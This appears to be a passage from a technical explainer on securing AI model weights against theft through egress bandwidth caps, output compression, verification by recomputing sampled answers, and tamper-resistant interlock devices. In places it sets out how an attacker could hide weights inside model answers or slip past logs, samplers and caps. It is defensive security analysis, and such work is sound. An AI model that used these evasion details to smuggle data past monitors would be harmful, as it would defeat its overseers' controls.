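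To choose a cap, the owner needs to know how quickly staff can respond. If staff need two days to notice a theft and cut the connection, and the thief can compress our model to 62.5 gigabytes, the combined cap for all the servers has to be just under 3 Mbit/s.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, as part of its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In the accompanying report, Anthropic described most of its new security measures as established good practice but called this one more experimental.

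Anthropic hoped to reduce the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's other security would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. So the limits weren't yet that low in May 2025, but introducing them had already required staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

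In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable protections for weights. It claimed only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August edition still lists them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten protections without saying which. The May 2025 announcement and the February report give no figure for the egress limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

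Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, initial discussions by May 2026 had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, though the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It planned to deploy systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future", but these will presumably still have to send answers to customers.

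### The answers set a floor

The owner can't cap outgoing traffic below what paying customers use. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 1 terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model is about the same size. Sending that much text takes an average of 93 Mbit/s, about 30 times the cap in the two-day example. An attacker who could replace all of the text with weights would need about a day to copy out the model.

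The estimate for OpenAI is probably too low. It starts with about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and assumes two bytes per token. That comes to 2 terabytes a day, but the post gives 500 gigabytes. Correcting this and keeping the post's other assumptions gives 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and the same range for the size of a leading model's weights. The post's author largely agreed.

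In replies to comments on the 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, its defenders also thought it reasonably likely that the data sent out by a company's best model would be comparable in size to its weights, and they called this a core assumption of the method. If a service sends out far more data than the size of its model, a cap on total traffic gives the owner little time to stop the weights from leaving.

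An attacker probably couldn't replace every answer, because, as another commenter on the compression post pointed out, somebody would notice if all of OpenAI's requests failed for 24 hours. The spare capacity between normal traffic and the cap may matter more. A service that averages 93 Mbit/s needs a higher cap for busy periods. If the owner sets it at 186 Mbit/s, an attacker could use the spare half to send out another terabyte a day without disturbing any customer, so staff would have to notice the extra traffic itself.

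An attacker could also hide a little of the weights in each of many answers, which would be faster on a service with more users. A commenter on Greenblatt's post considered a leak of 128 bytes per user session. At that rate, leaking our terabyte would take about 65 years with 10 million sessions a month, or about eight months with a billion.

A cap gives much less protection when the secret is a small adapter for a public model. If a company's service normally sends 1 gigabyte a day, a 100-megabyte adapter could leave in 2.4 hours at that rate.

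### Compressing the answers

Text compresses better than weights do, so the owner can lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave. Software at the other end restores them for the customer. The cap applies to compressed bits, so an attacker who switches off the compression gains nothing.

A language model compresses text well because it predicts how likely each possible next token is. The compressor gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and the receiver decodes them by running the same model. In tests on real chatbot conversations, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced text to 18% of its original size. Adapters trained for particular subjects reduced it to 9%, or 10% when a program had to choose the adapter from the prompt alone. In the example with a terabyte of text a day, a theft would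 take between five and ten days in the worst case, instead of one.

This could make the cap in our two-day example practical for a medium-sized service. Suppose the owner's 50 servers together send 160 gigabytes of text a day, an average of 15 Mbit/s. Compressed to a tenth of their size, the answers need 1.5 Mbit/s. The cap is just under 3 Mbit/s, which leaves some room for busy periods. OpenAI's traffic would exceed the cap even at the lower estimate.

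Methods that change the wording can shrink the output further. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was about 3% of the original size. They also had a small model outside the cap draft an answer and ask a larger model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits had to leave. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. If it worked every time, it could extend the one-day theft to 250 days, but the researchers say it isn't ready for production.

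### Checking answers by recomputing them

A cap limits how much data leaves but doesn't check what the data is. In a November 2025 paper, revised in March 2026, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced the answers being sent out. One of them, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic.

To write an answer, a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving program uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so with the same weights, prompt and seed, the program should choose the same tokens again. An attacker who puts other information into the answer has to change some of those choices.

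In the proposed system, a server between the customers and the model logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and runs each prompt and its finished answer together through its own copy of the model. In one pass, the model calculates what it would have predicted at every position, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer. If the model would have chosen a different token at one position, its later predictions aren't affected, because each is based on the text that was actually sent.

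Honest answers don't match perfectly because GPUs round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the GPU is handling at once. Occasionally the difference changes the chosen token. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. The verifier therefore scores how likely each token is, given the seed and the usual rounding errors, and flags the unlikely ones.

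This puts a limit on what an attacker can send without a flag. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice there can carry at most

log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits

A token position can carry zero bits if only one token is acceptable there, and one bit if two are. Without checking, a 1,000-token answer could carry up to 17,000 bits if the vocabulary allows about 17 bits per token. If checking allows one token at 980 positions and two at the other 20, the answer can carry at most 20 bits, about 0.1% as much.

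The measured limit is less strict, because the verifier has to tolerate correctly chosen tokens that look suspicious. For the largest model tested, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by also checking whether a flagged token was among the model's top few predictions. If it was, an attacker had only those few tokens to choose from.

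The tests covered two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. Each model ran in vLLM and answered 500 prompts from real conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited an undetected attacker to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum amount of information. At that rate, a terabyte that could otherwise be sent out in about a day would take more than 200 days.

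The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. If the rate applies to tokens, 1% would mean up to ten false flags in an honest 1,000-token answer, and 0.01% would mean about one false flag in every ten such answers. Either way, staff couldn't treat a single flag as proof of theft. Rinberg and colleagues suggest adding up the scores by user, request or machine and investigating unusually high totals.

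### Does the thief really need 200 days?

A thief limited to 5 gigabytes a day, or 0.5% of a terabyte, would need 200 days to send the whole terabyte, but only about 12 days to send a model compressed 16-fold to 62.5 gigabytes. Without the check, sending the compressed model would take an hour and a half. The check still gives the owner far more time, but the owner would have to respond within days.

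The limit also applies only to a thief who tries to avoid detection. A thief who doesn't mind being caught can send weights as fast as the connection allows and hope to finish before anyone reacts. The cap is still needed alongside the check to slow that thief down.

In other respects, the estimate favours the attacker. It assumes an outside accomplice knows the model's probabilities for each answer, which would be hard without already having the model or a close copy. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller than the limit. A 200-day theft might also be pointless if better models came out in the meantime.

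But nobody has established how much an attacker could gain by choosing prompts that produce more positions with several plausible tokens. The tests used ordinary prompts and models far smaller than our example. They also didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a large model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Some versions accept more than one token at a position, which could allow more information through.

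Anthropic has started to use the idea. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 it had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also now signs all its internal token traffic so that it can detect changes. The signing has caught one very rare, harmless fault. The roadmap doesn't say how much information a thief could get past the prototype.

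### What the check relies on

The calculation holds only if the attacker who controls the model's server can't interfere with the rest of the system. Rinberg and colleagues list five assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The log contains every message exactly as it was sent, and nobody can change it later.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which messages the verifier will check.
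- The verification server can't leak the weights itself.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the random numbers used to write the answers.

They also assume that no side channels exist, and they don't try to stop someone from physically stealing the hardware.

Checking a random sample of messages takes less work than checking all of them. If 1% of messages contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the sample must be 12,460 messages. But an attacker who knew which messages the verifier would choose could put stolen data only in the others.

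The log is a particular problem in key gating because only the guest sees both the plaintext answer and the encrypted version it sends. If the guest writes the log, an attacker who controls the guest can record an honest answer and send something else. The guest would normally choose the random numbers too, so the attacker could control those as well. The owner has to move logging and random number generation to something the attacker doesn't control.

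### Where should the limiter stand?

A program in the guest could count outgoing bytes and block further traffic at the cap, and the owner could confirm from the measurement that the approved image contains the program. But an attacker who takes over the guest can switch the program off.

The host can enforce a cap from outside the guest. It already carries all the guest's network traffic and can count bytes without decrypting anything. This works well when the operator is honest and the attacker is an outsider who broke into the guest through a malicious request. It is probably the easiest useful protection to add against such an attacker.

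However, whoever controls the host can remove its cap. A dishonest operator who breaks into the guest can also copy the weights without using the internet connection, by passing them through the memory the guest shares with the host and saving them to a disk from there. A cap on the connection leaving the building then helps only if the operator can't carry the disk out.

A stronger cap therefore needs a separate device that the operator can't reconfigure. Every cable that could carry data out of the cluster has to pass through such a device, including the cables for remote management and external storage.

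| What the attacker controls | Cap in the guest | Cap on the host | Cap on a separate device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest only | Attacker can remove it | Works | Works |
| Guest and host, from a distance | Attacker can remove it | Attacker can remove it | Works if the attacker can't control the device |
| Guest, host and building | Attacker can remove it | Attacker can remove it | Attacker may bypass the device or carry out a disk |

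Researchers have proposed similar devices for checking that a data centre keeps to an agreement on AI. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes an "interlock" that all traffic from the isolated computers has to pass through. The party checking the agreement controls the interlock, which records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. The commitments are values, such as hashes, that fix what was sent without revealing it.

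The checking party then picks outputs at random and asks the data centre's operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict them well. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry. The paper applies this limit to the results of undeclared work, but it would also apply to stolen weights. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The design is still a proposal, with a plan for a prototype and no test results.

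*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, with network taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside. The taps hash the traffic so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A tap that only records traffic could provide evidence of a theft but couldn't stop one, so a model owner would also need a device that can block or slow the traffic.

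Someone also has to protect the device. In a cloud company's data centre, the owner could have a third party install, seal and inspect it. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the building and could open the server or take out its disks. The device RAND proposed for its highest security level avoids this weakness because the limit is part of the hardware that holds the weights.

### Checking answers without showing them to the operator

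Recomputing an answer, unlike counting bytes, reveals what customers write, because the checker needs the prompt and the answer in plaintext. Many customers use a confidential guest to hide both from the operator, so an ordinary verification server run by the operator would expose what the guest is protecting.

The owner could put the checker in a separate TEE. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a TEE mainly to prevent an attacker from tampering with the check, but it would also hide the text from the operator. Customers' software would have to verify the checker's attestation as well as the guest's, since both would handle their prompts.

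A private check of one answer from our example model could combine these proposals:

1. A separate device records a hash of the encrypted request and a hash of the encrypted answer as they pass, and supplies the seed.
2. The operator keeps the encrypted messages, which it can't read.
3. The checker picks the answer at random, gets the two messages from the operator and compares them with the device's hashes.
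4. The guest sends the checker the keys for those messages over an encrypted connection.
5. The checker decrypts the messages, recomputes the answer with the device's seed and reports only whether it passed.

The hashes address the false-log problem. If a compromised guest had sent stolen data, it couldn't later show the checker an honest answer, because that answer wouldn't match what the device recorded. If the guest refused to supply the keys, the owner could count that as a failure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, uses signed hashes in the same way to keep business secrets and customer data from the party doing the checking.

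The ICML paper lists three ways to keep the recomputation private. The operator can do it inside an enclosure that the checking party controls, or the checking party can do it inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Rinberg and colleagues write that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, so a 1,000-token answer would take days at best. For now, a large service would need some kind of enclosure.

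A checker in a TEE also needs the weights, so the KMS has to release the data key to another machine, which puts the plaintext weights in one more place. The checker's image can be simpler than the guest's because it doesn't need to be fast or serve customers directly, but it still processes text that an attacker may have written. If the checker uses the same processors as the guest, a hardware attack that breaks one TEE may break both. Different hardware would reduce that risk but could add rounding differences, which the verifier would have to tolerate too.

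The owner can limit the checker's outbound traffic much more strictly than the guest's, because the checker only has to send a verdict. If a separate device lets through one bit for each answer checked, an attacker who took over the checker would need 8 trillion verdicts to send our terabyte of weights, or 500 billion after 16-fold compression.
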